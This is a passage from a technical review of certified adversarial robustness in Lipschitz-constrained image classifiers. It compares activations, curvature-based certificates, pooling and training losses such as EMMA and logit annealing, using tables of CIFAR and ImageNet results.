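MaxMin folds the plane along the line where its two inputs are equal. Singla and colleagues asked which other piecewise linear activations preserve gradients. Suppose an activation applies an orthogonal matrix Q₁ on one side of the plane v · z = 0 and a different orthogonal matrix Q₂ on the other, where v has length 1. They proved that the activation is continuous if and only if

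Q₂ = Q₁(I − 2vvᵀ).

The matrix in brackets is a Householder transformation, the mirror reflection that reverses v. No other matrix works, because continuity requires Q₁ and Q₂ to agree on the dividing plane, so Q₁ᵀQ₂ leaves every vector in that plane unchanged. This product is also orthogonal, so it must send v to either v or −v. If it sent v to v, Q₁ and Q₂ would be equal, so two different matrices must be related by the reflection. Any continuous activation of this kind therefore folds its input wherever it switches from one matrix to another.

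The two-dimensional Householder activation leaves the pair (z₁, z₂) unchanged if z₁ sin(θ/2) > z₂ cos(θ/2), and otherwise maps it to

(z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ, z₁ sin θ − z₂ cos θ).

This folds the plane along a line at angle θ/2 to the first axis. Setting θ = 90° gives MaxMin, and θ = 0 gives (z₁, −|z₂|). The network learns one angle for each pair of channels, starting from 90°. This activation takes slightly more computation than MaxMin. LipConvnet-15 classified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 7.35 seconds with it and 7.23 seconds with MaxMin.

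Learning the angle adds less flexibility than it seems to, because rotating the pair, applying MaxMin and rotating back gives the same fold, and the neighbouring linear layers can absorb the rotations. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022) proves that 1-Lipschitz networks with absolute-value, GroupSort or Householder activations can represent the same functions on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Any benefit must therefore come from easier training, or from SOC layers being unable to represent every rotation they might need to absorb.

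Replacing MaxMin helped mostly in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, it changed certified accuracy at 108/255 by between −0.1 and +1.4 points in networks of up to 30 layers, and raised it by 3.7 points at 35 layers and 4.4 points at 40. Singla and colleagues also built activations with several folds. When they combined each version with their new loss, the one with four linear regions and three learned angles per pair certified fewer images at 108/255 than the simple fold at seven of the eight depths.

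A more expressive activation than MaxMin exists. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* considers the zigzag function that equals x + 1 up to −1/2, −x from there to 1/2, and x − 1 beyond. No 1-Lipschitz network with MaxMin can represent it exactly. MaxMin is equivalent to a rotation, an absolute value on one coordinate, and a rotation back. Let x₀ be the point where the network's first real fold occurs, and let t be the slope of the folded coordinate there. After the fold, the images of x₀ − d and x₀ + d agree in that coordinate, so they are at most 2d√(1 − t²) apart, and no later 1-Lipschitz layer can increase that distance. But the zigzag values at these inputs differ by 2d − 2 for large d, which eventually exceeds that limit.

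The paper's N-activation has the zigzag shape with two learned turning points, and networks that use it can represent every continuous piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz real-valued function of one variable. This extra expressive power made little difference in classifiers. Replacing MaxMin with the N-activation changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by between −0.6 and +0.9 points across three layer types and three datasets. Initialization mattered far more. With AOL layers on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 60.7% when the activation was initialized to be equivalent to MaxMin and 51.2% when it was initialized as the identity.

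### Certificate regularization

Cross-entropy loss flattens out once the correct class is well ahead, so training stops widening the margin even if the network could go further. Singla and colleagues subtract a reward from the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − γ · max(0, M/√2),

where M is the margin of the correct class and γ sets the strength of the reward. Without the maximum, the extra term would also penalize misclassified images, whose margins are negative. They tried this first and found that it left the certificates of correctly classified images small.

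They chose γ using LipConvnet-5 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images held out from training:

| γ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.82% | 59.66% | 42.78% | 26.92% |
| 0.1 | 75.58% | 59.74% | 42.94% | 28.04% |
| 0.25 | 75.54% | 60.22% | 43.98% | 29.50% |
| 0.5 | 75.30% | 60.08% | 45.36% | 31.88% |
| 0.75 | 74.14% | 60.36% | 46.08% | 33.44% |
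| 1 | 73.86% | 60.30% | 46.80% | 34.60% |

The reward hardly changes certified accuracy at the smallest radius and raises it most at the largest. They settled on γ = 0.5, but the descriptions of the main results give 0.1. The gains on CIFAR-10 are consistent with 0.5.

The next table shows certified accuracy (%) as Singla and colleagues added their changes one after another. CR stands for certificate regularization. They left LLN out of the CIFAR-10 networks because it made little difference there.

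| LipConvnet | CIFAR-100 at 36/255: MaxMin | + LLN | + Householder | + CR | CIFAR-10 at 108/255: MaxMin | + Householder | + CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.86 | 31.93 | 32.64 | 32.99 | 27.09 | 27.39 | 32.38 |
| 10 | 29.39 | 33.32 | 34.30 | 34.53 | 29.15 | 29.90 | 34.15 |
| 15 | 28.81 | 33.52 | 33.97 | 34.54 | 29.66 | 31.10 | 35.47 |
| 20 | 29.34 | 33.48 | 34.22 | 34.77 | 31.08 | 30.99 | 36.04 |
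| 25 | 28.59 | 32.87 | 34.00 | 34.09 | 28.60 | 29.83 | 34.92 |
| 30 | 28.74 | 32.82 | 33.72 | 34.17 | 28.05 | 29.35 | 34.08 |
| 35 | 28.34 | 32.10 | 32.80 | 33.64 | 27.20 | 30.85 | 35.21 |
| 40 | 28.00 | 29.71 | 32.79 | 32.57 | 24.13 | 28.48 | 32.87 |

On CIFAR-10, regularization raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 4.2 to 5.1 points at every depth, a gain too consistent to be chance. Singla and colleagues put the loss of clean accuracy at no more than 0.56 points, but they compare the final network with the original MaxMin one, so the gains from the Householder activation offset part of the loss from regularization. Compared with the same network without regularization, clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

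### Certifying a small curved network

An LLN certificate is easy to compute because the last layer is linear, so the surface where two scores tie is a plane. Replacing that layer with a small neural network allows curved boundaries between classes but requires a different certificate. Singla and Feizi took one from their earlier paper, *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which limits how fast a network's gradient can change, whereas a Lipschitz bound limits the gradient itself.

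Let f be the score of class A minus that of a rival B, and let y₀ be a point where f is positive. Suppose that f starts at G, that its gradient at y₀ has length s, and that it never curves downwards more sharply than K in any direction. After a step of length r, f is at least

G − s·r − K·r²/2,

which stays positive up to r = (√(s² + 2KG) − s)/K. With G, s and K all equal to 1, the prediction is safe up to a distance of 0.73. If f had no curvature, the distance would be 1.

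The published method gives at least this radius and can give more, because it uses the actual shape of f. For a number η ≥ 0, it computes

d(η) = the minimum over y of ½‖y − y₀‖² + η·f(y).

At the nearest boundary point, f is zero and the expression equals half the squared distance to the boundary. The minimum over all y cannot be larger than this, so √(2·d(η)) is a safe radius for every η with d(η) above zero. Finding that minimum is hard for an arbitrary network, but if f never curves downwards more sharply than K, the expression is convex for every η up to 1/K, and standard methods find its global minimum. The method then searches for the η that gives the largest radius. If the minimising y lies on the boundary, the certificate is exact, because no boundary point can be closer.

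For a network with one hidden layer, the curvature bound follows from the weights. The matrix of second derivatives of f at a point y is

Σⱼ aⱼ · σ″(zⱼ) · uⱼuⱼᵀ,

where uⱼ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j, zⱼ is the unit's input, and aⱼ is the difference between its outgoing weights to A and B. Only σ″, the second derivative of the activation, depends on y. For softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU, it lies between 0 and 1/4. Setting it to 1/4 where aⱼ is negative and to 0 elsewhere gives the most downward curvature possible, and the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is −K. ReLU itself has a corner where the second derivative does not exist, so this method does not cover it.

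With more hidden layers, the bound on K involves products of norms and becomes very loose. For ordinarily trained sigmoid networks on MNIST, the average certified radius was 0.485 with one hidden layer, 0.069 with two and 0.005 with three. A training penalty on K, called curvature regularization, raised the averages to 0.85, 1.08 and 1.05. In a one-hidden-layer network, it also raised the share of test images with an exact certificate from 2% to 44%.

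A one-hidden-layer softplus network trained with the penalty and adversarial training reached 98.7% clean accuracy on MNIST and 69.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.58. The best network in the same comparison that used convex relaxation or interval bounds reached 45.0% certified accuracy. Shallow, fully connected networks perform poorly on CIFAR-10, and Singla and Feizi left that dataset out of this comparison.

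### From features back to the image

The 2022 method, CRC-Lip, uses such a one-hidden-layer network as the head on top of LipConvnet. The convolutional part g is 1-Lipschitz, so a change to the image shorter than R moves the features by less than R. If the head's prediction is constant within distance R of g(x), the whole network's prediction is therefore constant within distance R of x. The certificate may understate the network's robustness, since the ball in feature space can contain points that no nearby image produces. LLN is the special case of a linear head, where K is zero and the distance to the boundary is (s_A − s_B)/‖w_A − w_B‖.

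Swapping in the head without changing the training gave high clean accuracy but often very small certified radii. Singla and Feizi therefore use a form of adversarial training that perturbs the head's input, g(x), instead of the image. They search within a distance ρ of g(x) for the point where the head's loss is largest, then train the network on the loss at that point plus γ times the bound on the head's curvature. They set ρ to 36/255 and γ to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and ρ to 0.2 and γ to 0.75 on CIFAR-100.

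Searching in feature space avoids repeated passes through the SOC layers. It also covers every change to the image of length at most ρ, because any such change keeps the features inside the ball. If the search finds the worst point, training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas ordinary adversarial training minimises a lower bound. To train the convolutional layers, Singla and Feizi take the gradient at the point the search found and pass it back to g(x) unchanged, as though the search had added a fixed offset. They leave open whether a more principled rule would work better.

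The curved head makes the certificate slower to compute. LLN needs a subtraction and a division for each rival class, but CRC-Lip has to solve an optimization problem for each, which means nine problems per image on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100. Singla and Feizi found that solving all 99 took too much computation, so they checked only the ten classes with the highest scores. Their CIFAR-100 certificates therefore don't rule out a switch to one of the other 90 classes. Switching to one of those usually takes a larger perturbation, so the effect may be small, but a full check could only lower the reported figures.

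### Pooling by distance

LipConvnet shrinks an image by applying invertible downsampling and an SOC layer, then keeping the larger value from each pair of channels. The maximum is 1-Lipschitz, but so are many other functions of two numbers, such as √(x² + y²), which the maximum approximates badly when x and y are large and equal.

Singla and Feizi replace the maximum with the distance from the point (x, y) to a curve. The distance to any fixed set is 1-Lipschitz. If p is the nearest point of the set to b, then the set's distance from a is at most ‖a − p‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖ + ‖b − p‖, so the distances from a and b differ by at most ‖a − b‖. The curve can have trainable parameters. They tested a curve made of two rays from the origin at angles θ and −θ to the first axis, with the distance counted as negative inside the wedge between them. With θ = 45°, the point (3, 4) is outside the wedge and gives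 0.71, while (4, 3) is inside and gives −0.71.

They present this projection pooling as a preliminary design and leave the search for better curves to others.

### A cheaper gradient for SOC

For an SOC layer with input x and skew-symmetric matrix A, ordinary backpropagation works out a separate weight gradient for each convolution in the exponential series. Singla and Feizi approximate the sum of these gradients with a single one,

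−(uvᵀ − vuᵀ),

where u = x + Ax/2! + A²x/3! + … and v = q − Aq/2! + A²q/3! − …, with q the gradient at the layer's output. The layer already computes u on the forward pass and v on the backward pass, so it only has to store them.

The approximation is exact up to terms that contain A twice, the first of which has a coefficient of 1/12. The paper treats these terms as negligible, but in an SOC layer with a 3 by 3 kernel, A can have a norm of up to 2.1. Since 2.1²/12 is 0.37, the first error term can be more than a third as large as the leading term. The shortcut is therefore justified mainly by experiment. On CIFAR-10, it changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by between −1.3 and +0.4 points. An inexact gradient can lead training to worse weights, but the certificates for those weights remain valid.

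The reduction in training time grows with depth. An epoch on CIFAR-10 went from 31 to 25 seconds for LipConvnet-5, a reduction of 17%, and from 156 to 106 seconds for LipConvnet-40, a reduction of 32%. From 25 layers upwards, the reduction was always about 30%.

### Results by depth

The table shows Singla and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The baseline uses max pooling and LLN. "Pooling" replaces only max pooling with projection pooling, and "full" combines projection pooling, the CRC-Lip head and the faster gradient.

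| LipConvnet | Clean: baseline | Clean: full | 36/255: baseline | 36/255: pooling | 36/255: full | 108/255: baseline | 108/255: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.68 | 79.36 | 60.09 | 62.17 | 67.13 | 27.45 | 38.19 |
| 10 | 77.73 | 79.57 | 62.82 | 62.02 | 66.75 | 30.09 | 38.60 |
| 15 | 77.78 | 79.44 | 62.75 | 63.14 | 66.99 | 31.38 | 38.30 |
| 20 | 77.50 | 79.13 | 63.31 | 63.25 | 66.45 | 31.53 | 38.12 |
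| 25 | 77.18 | 79.19 | 62.46 | 60.13 | 66.28 | 31.16 | 37.99 |
| 30 | 74.43 | 78.64 | 59.65 | 59.17 | 66.05 | 29.16 | 37.30 |
| 35 | 72.73 | 78.57 | 57.18 | 56.71 | 65.94 | 28.09 | 37.63 |
| 40 | 71.33 | 78.41 | 55.74 | 54.22 | 65.51 | 26.06 | 37.30 |

Clean and certified accuracy both rose, which is unusual, since methods that widen margins usually reduce clean accuracy. For LipConvnet-15, clean accuracy rose from 77.78% to 79.44%. Certified accuracy rose from 62.75% to 66.99% at an l2 radius of 36/255, and from 31.38% to 38.30% at 108/255.

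Projection pooling contributed little to this. By itself, it raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.1 points in the shallowest network, but at the other depths the change ranged from +0.4 to −2.3 points. On CIFAR-100, it raised certified accuracy for LipConvnet-5 and lowered it at every other depth. Adding the CRC-Lip head to the networks with projection pooling raised certified accuracy by 3.2 to 11.3 points on CIFAR-10. Singla and Feizi did not test the head with max pooling, so projection pooling might still help when combined with the head, but their results provide no evidence that it does.

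The baseline loses accuracy beyond about 25 layers. At 40 layers its clean accuracy falls to 71.33%, while the full version's is still 78.41%. Depth harms Cayley layers even more than BCOP. In tests by Singla and colleagues, the certified accuracy of networks with Cayley layers at radius 36/255 fell from 55.92% with 5 layers to 27.90% with 40.

The decline looks like a training problem. In the original SOC network with 40 layers, certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 rose by 3.9 points when only LLN was added, and by 3.7 when only MaxMin was replaced with the Householder activation. Both changes raised accuracy much less in shallow networks, and the Householder activation adds no expressive power when the linear layers are flexible enough.

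On CIFAR-10, CRC-Lip nearly eliminates the loss of certified accuracy in deeper networks, but the full version still certified the most images at 36/255 with LipConvnet-5, whose epochs take a quarter as long as those of LipConvnet-40. The gain of almost ten points at 40 layers therefore largely recovers accuracy that the baseline had lost with depth. On CIFAR-100, some depth did help. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 36.05% with LipConvnet-5 to 39.27% with LipConvnet-25, then fell slightly to 38.69% with LipConvnet-40.

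### How much of the gain was new?

Singla and Feizi report gains over the best baseline in their own tables, which does not use certificate regularization. The earlier paper had already reached much higher figures at the larger radii by using certificate regularization. The table compares the best CIFAR-10 result at each radius, regardless of network depth.

| Radius | Best baseline | Best with certificate regularization | Best full version | Reported gain | Gain over the better earlier figure |
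|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 63.31% | 62.96% | 67.13% | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| 72/255 | 46.42% | 48.69% | 53.17% | 6.75 | 4.48 |
| 108/255 | 31.53% | 36.04% | 38.60% | 7.07 | 2.56 |

At 108/255, regularization had already achieved nearly two thirds of the reported gain. At 36/255, the gain is unchanged if only these two papers are compared, but it falls to 2.7 points against the largest CPL network of Meunier and colleagues, which had certified 64.4%. The full version still has higher clean accuracy. At any depth up to 25 layers, it is about three points above the 76.34% of the regularized network that certified 36.04% at 108/255.

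On CIFAR-100, reported certified accuracy at radius 108/255 rose by 5.59 points, from 14.70% to 20.29%. The gain was about 4.4 points over the best earlier network with certificate regularization, which had 15.92%, though this comparison is subject to the shortcut of checking only ten classes.

The experiments also don't separate the effect of the curved head from the effect of its training. The baseline trains with plain cross-entropy, while CRC-Lip trains on the worst point in a ball around the features. One could train a linear last layer the same way. With two classes, the worst change of length ρ lowers the score gap by exactly ρ · ‖w_A − w_B‖, so this training would amount to requiring a wider margin. In the later experiments with N-activations, SOC networks with MaxMin, a linear last layer and a margin loss reached 36.0% certified accuracy at 108/255 and 74.5% clean accuracy, which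 are 2.6 and about five points below the best CRC-Lip network. The architecture and training schedule also differed, but the comparison suggests that a suitable loss accounts for much of the certified accuracy at large radii, and that the curved head may matter more for clean accuracy.

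## How does the training loss trade clean accuracy for certified radius?

A network's layers limit how fast its scores can change, and the training loss determines which images get wide margins within that limit. A loss that requires larger margins usually gives larger certified radii but more errors on unmodified images. One or two numbers in the loss control much of this tradeoff, so a designer can adjust it without changing the layers.

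### When cross-entropy stops pushing

Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the probability exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Raising the correct score lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, so the gradient with respect to that score shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1.

How soon the push fades depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the correct class leads each of nine rivals by 0.5 in a 1-Lipschitz network, which gives a certified radius of 0.354. Here p is 0.15 and the push is 0.85. Multiplying all the scores by 8 raises p to 0.86 and cuts the push to 0.14. Multiplying them by 32 instead cuts the push to about one millionth. The certified radius is 0.354 in all three cases, so a network with large scores stops learning from this image while its radius is still small.

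Training can enlarge an ordinary network's scores without limit. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove that cross-entropy can approach zero only if the network's Lipschitz constant grows without bound. In their MNIST network, the largest spectral norm grew fivefold over 25 epochs while accuracy stayed around 99%.

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot lower its loss this way, and its images compete for margin. Let x and x′ be correctly classified images of classes A and B at a distance D from each other. The gap between the two scores is at least M(x) at the first image and at most −M(x′) at the second, and it can change by at most √2 · D on the way. Therefore

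M(x) + M(x′) ≤ √2 · D.

If two images on opposite sides of the decision boundary are 1 apart, their certified radii add up to at most 1, and moving the boundary away from one image moves it towards the other.

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that no training image had a margin above 2.0 in the networks whose margins they plotted, even when they increased the reward for wide margins. They attribute this ceiling to the limited complexity of Lipschitz networks, from which they derive a lower bound on the margin loss. But the bound is too loose to explain the ceiling. It subtracts twice a complexity term, and they show only that this term is at most L/τ times the average length of the inputs, where τ is the target margin. A CIFAR-10 image whose values average 0.5 has a length of at least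 27.7, so with L and τ equal to 1, the lower bound on the loss is negative.

### Asking for a fixed margin

The hinge loss sets an explicit target m for the margin:

loss = max(0, m − M).

Setting m = √2 · ε makes the loss of a 1-Lipschitz network zero exactly when the network classifies the image correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. This gives m = 0.20 for a radius of 36/255 and m = 0.60 for 108/255. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is the same for every image whose margin is below m, and zero for images whose margin is above it.

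Béthune and colleagues also study a loss that keeps rewarding the margin M beyond the target m, −M + α · max(0, m − M). When α is small, training mostly maximises the average margin, which can produce a poor classifier. For example, three images of class A might lie on a line at positions 0, 0 and 2, and three of class B at 1, 3 and 3. A 1-Lipschitz score that zigzags between 0.5 and −0.5 classifies all six correctly, each with a margin of 0.5, for a total of 3. A score that falls steadily with slope 1 has a total margin of 5, counting errors as negative, but it misclassifies at least one image because the A at 2 lies beyond the B at 1. The total is higher because the four images at the ends gain more margin than the two in the middle lose.

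Prach and Lampert, who introduced AOL layers, combined a target margin with cross-entropy. Their loss subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature t:

loss = −t · log p, with p = the correct class's entry in softmax((s − m·y)/t).

Here y is a vector with a 1 in the correct class's place and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, the loss simplifies to

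t · log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)).

As the temperature t approaches zero, this becomes the hinge loss. When t is very large, every image gets nearly the same push, as it would if training maximised the average margin. The offset sets the margin at which the push fades, and the temperature sets how abruptly it fades. Lipschitz-margin training also subtracts an amount from the correct class's score, but that amount depends on the network's current Lipschitz constant.

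### A separate offset for each rival

GloRo leaves the layers unconstrained, so its loss also has to control the Lipschitz constant. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, give the score of its extra "not certified" class as

s⊥ = the largest value of sᵢ + ε · Kⱼᵢ over all rivals i, with Kⱼᵢ = ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ · K.

Here j is the predicted class, wⱼ and wᵢ are rows of the last layer, and K bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer. If s⊥ exceeds sⱼ, another class might score higher than j within radius ε, so the network returns "not certified". During training, cross-entropy lowers s⊥ along with the scores of the wrong classes.

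The extra class reflects only the most threatening rival, and that rival keeps changing when there are many classes. In the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, it differed from the previous epoch's for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Hu, Zou and colleagues compare this to a game of whack-a-mole. Their loss, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), gives every rival its own offset:

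loss = −log( exp(s_y) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ + εᵢ · K_yi) ).

For a rival i of the correct class y, εᵢ is the current safe distance (s_y − sᵢ)/K_yi, clipped to the range [0, ε]. A rival that scores higher than the correct class gets no offset, so the loss treats it as ordinary cross-entropy would. If the rival scores lower, but not by enough for a certificate, the offset raises its score to exactly that of the correct class. Once the gap is large enough, the rival gets the full offset ε · K_yi, and the loss pushes its score down less as the gap grows. Training treats εᵢ as a constant when computing gradients because the offset would otherwise cancel the rival's score.

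EMMA needs no separate temperature when the weights are unconstrained, because training sets the scale of the scores. Doubling all the scores doubles K_yi too, so the effect on the loss is the same as halving a temperature.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the correct class A a score of 2.1 and its rivals B and C scores of 1.6 and 1.0. If every K_yi is √2, a target radius of 108/255 requires a margin of 0.599. A leads B by only 0.5, so the prediction is not certified at this radius.

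For cross-entropy with an offset of 0.599 and a temperature of 0.25, A's score drops to 1.501. After division by 0.25, the three scores are 6.00, 6.40 and 4.00, and p is 0.38. Under EMMA, B's safe distance is 0.354, so its offset lifts it by 0.5 to 2.1. C's safe distance is 0.778, which EMMA cuts to 0.424, so C rises by 0.599 to 1.599. The softmax of 2.1, 2.1 and 1.599 again gives p = 0.38. But the two losses push on the rivals differently:

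| Loss | Upward push on A | Downward push on B | Downward push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Offset 0.599, temperature 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| EMMA | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The hinge loss puts no downward pressure on the score of class C, and the low-temperature loss puts almost none. EMMA pushes that score down about four times as hard as the offset loss does, which helps if C would otherwise later become the closest competitor to the correct class.

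Hu, Zou and colleagues compared EMMA with an earlier GloRo loss modelled on TRADES, an adversarial training method that balances clean accuracy against robustness. They used a plain convolutional network and LiResNet, whose blocks add a convolution's output to its input. Both networks had 12 blocks with 256 channels. They measured certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

| Network | Dataset | Clean: TRADES | Clean: EMMA | Certified: TRADES | Certified: EMMA |
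|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Plain | CIFAR-100 | 53.4% | 50.6% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| Plain | Tiny ImageNet | 42.2% | 40.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-100 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 37.3% | 37.8% |
| LiResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 45.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

EMMA certified more images in every case, with larger gains on the datasets with many classes. On those datasets it also lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 to 3.6 points, so part of the gain may come from requiring more margin rather than from distributing it better. Hu, Zou and colleagues also tried giving every rival class the full offset from the start. They report that this constrained the network too strongly and gave worse results overall, but they publish no figures.

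### Logit annealing

Lai and colleagues start from Prach and Lampert's loss and multiply it by a factor that shrinks as p grows:

loss = −t · (1 − p)^β · log p.

They call this logit annealing and usually set t = 0.75, m = 2 and β = 5. An offset of 2 corresponds to a certified radius of 1.41, more than three times 108/255, so most images never reach it. With two classes, the push on the correct score at different margins is:

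| Margin | Without the factor | With the factor, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The factor in logit annealing shifts the emphasis of training from images with wide margins to images with narrow ones, whereas certificate regularization rewards every increase in a positive margin equally. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization added and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also varied less with logit annealing than with certificate regularization.

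The next table shows accuracy (%) before and after Lai and colleagues switched to logit annealing. The LipConvnet networks have ten BRO layers, and their baseline loss is plain cross-entropy.

| Network | Dataset | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipConvnet-10 | CIFAR-10 | 77.5 → 76.9 | 62.1 → 63.4 | 44.8 → 47.2 | 29.2 → 32.6 |
| LipConvnet-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.5 → 48.6 | 34.1 → 35.4 | 22.6 → 24.5 | 14.4 → 16.1 |
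| BRONet-M | CIFAR-10 | 80.5 → 81.2 | 68.9 → 69.7 | 56.3 → 55.6 | 42.7 → 40.7 |
| BRONet-L | CIFAR-10 | 81.0 → 81.6 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 57.1 → 57.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| BRONet-L | CIFAR-100 | 53.6 → 54.3 | 40.2 → 40.2 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 19.2 → 20.3 |
| BRONet | Tiny ImageNet | 40.5 → 41.2 | 26.9 → 29.0 | 17.1 → 19.0 | 10.1 → 12.1 |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 48.8 → 49.3 | 36.4 → 37.6 | 25.8 → 27.9 | 17.5 → 19.6 |

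On CIFAR-10, changing BRONet's loss mostly traded some certified accuracy at 108/255 for slightly higher clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, it improved every figure. The loss also accounts for much of BRONet's lead over LiResNet on ImageNet. Changing only LiResNet's loss raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%, and the new layers and pooling added another percentage point.

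These results don't show that the annealing factor causes the gain over plain cross-entropy. Lai and colleagues tried β = 1, 3, 5 and 7 on CIFAR-100. As β grew, certified accuracy stayed between 35.5% and 35.7% at radius 36/255 and fell from 17.2% to 16.1% at 108/255. They did not report β = 0, which gives Prach and Lampert's original loss, so the offset and temperature may account for most of that gain.

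### A temperature is a Lipschitz constant

If s is a 1-Lipschitz score function, dividing it by the temperature t gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/t. The softmax receives only the divided scores, so training a 1-Lipschitz network at temperature t is equivalent to training a network with a Lipschitz limit of 1/t at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.25 corresponds to a limit of 4. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to drop the temperature and adjust the Lipschitz limit L directly.

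Rescaling the scores after training doesn't change the certified radius, but the limit used during training affects which weights the network learns. With a low limit, the network can make its probabilities more confident only by moving the boundary further from the images. A higher limit allows confident probabilities at small distances, so the network can fit difficult images close to the boundary.

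Béthune and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network of 1.6 million parameters. They multiplied the scores by an inverse temperature τ, which therefore acts as the Lipschitz limit. The last column gives accuracy under a gradient attack of size 36/255.

| Lipschitz limit | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Attacked at 36/255 |
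|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 39.5% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 43.4% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% | 56.8% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% |

The best limit is 2 for a target radius of 36/255, 1 for 72/255 and 0.5 for 108/255. Tightening the limit further lowers both clean and certified accuracy. The absolute figures are low partly because training used no data augmentation. In another experiment, an even smaller 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a suitable loss setting, so the 1-Lipschitz constraint alone does not explain low clean accuracy.

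Chiron and colleagues ran a similar sweep with a larger network, a ResNet-18 made of orthogonal layers:

| Lipschitz limit | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Under AutoAttack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Raising the limit from 4 to 32 added 8.5 points of clean accuracy but halved certified accuracy. Much of that loss comes from looser certificates rather than successful attacks. At a limit of 128, the certificate covered almost no images at 36/255, yet about a third withstood attacks 3.5 times that size. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy also grew in Béthune and colleagues' sweep, from 2.5 points at the lowest limit to about 22 at the highest.

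The final value of τ seems to matter more than its starting value. Béthune and colleagues trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, starting τ at 1 for one and 4 for the other and moving both to 2. Their validation accuracies were 77.5% and 77.2%, and they predicted the same class for 93.5% of the validation images. The trade-off also depends on the amount of training data. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a limit of 1 gave higher clean accuracy than a limit of 8 (38.5% against 37.8%) and higher certified accuracy at 36/255 (31.3% against 25.4%).

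Chiron and colleagues' method, LiST, chooses the limit L automatically by calibration. A calibrated classifier is right on, say, 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. After each epoch, LiST finds the temperature that would best calibrate the network on held-out images and divides L by it. This lowers L when the network is overconfident and raises it when the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35.

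Calibration is a poor guide if the aim is certified accuracy. The resulting LiST network had 86.6% clean accuracy but 34.5% certified accuracy at 36/255, and another table in the same paper gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss lowered clean accuracy to 76.9% and raised certified accuracy to 63.1%, while the network remained well calibrated.

### Two models that tie at one radius

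The largest CPL and AOL networks show how much a comparison at a single radius can leave out. The table compares their published CIFAR-10 results, as Lai and colleagues list them, with two rows from Béthune and colleagues' sweep.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL XL | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| Small network, limit 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
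| Same network, limit 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |

CPL XL and AOL Large have almost the same certified accuracy at radius 36/255, but CPL XL is 6.9 points ahead in clean accuracy and AOL Large is 16 points ahead at 108/255. Changing only the loss temperature in the small network produced the same pattern, with differences of 11.1 points in clean accuracy and 16.2 points at 108/255. The loss alone can therefore produce differences this large.

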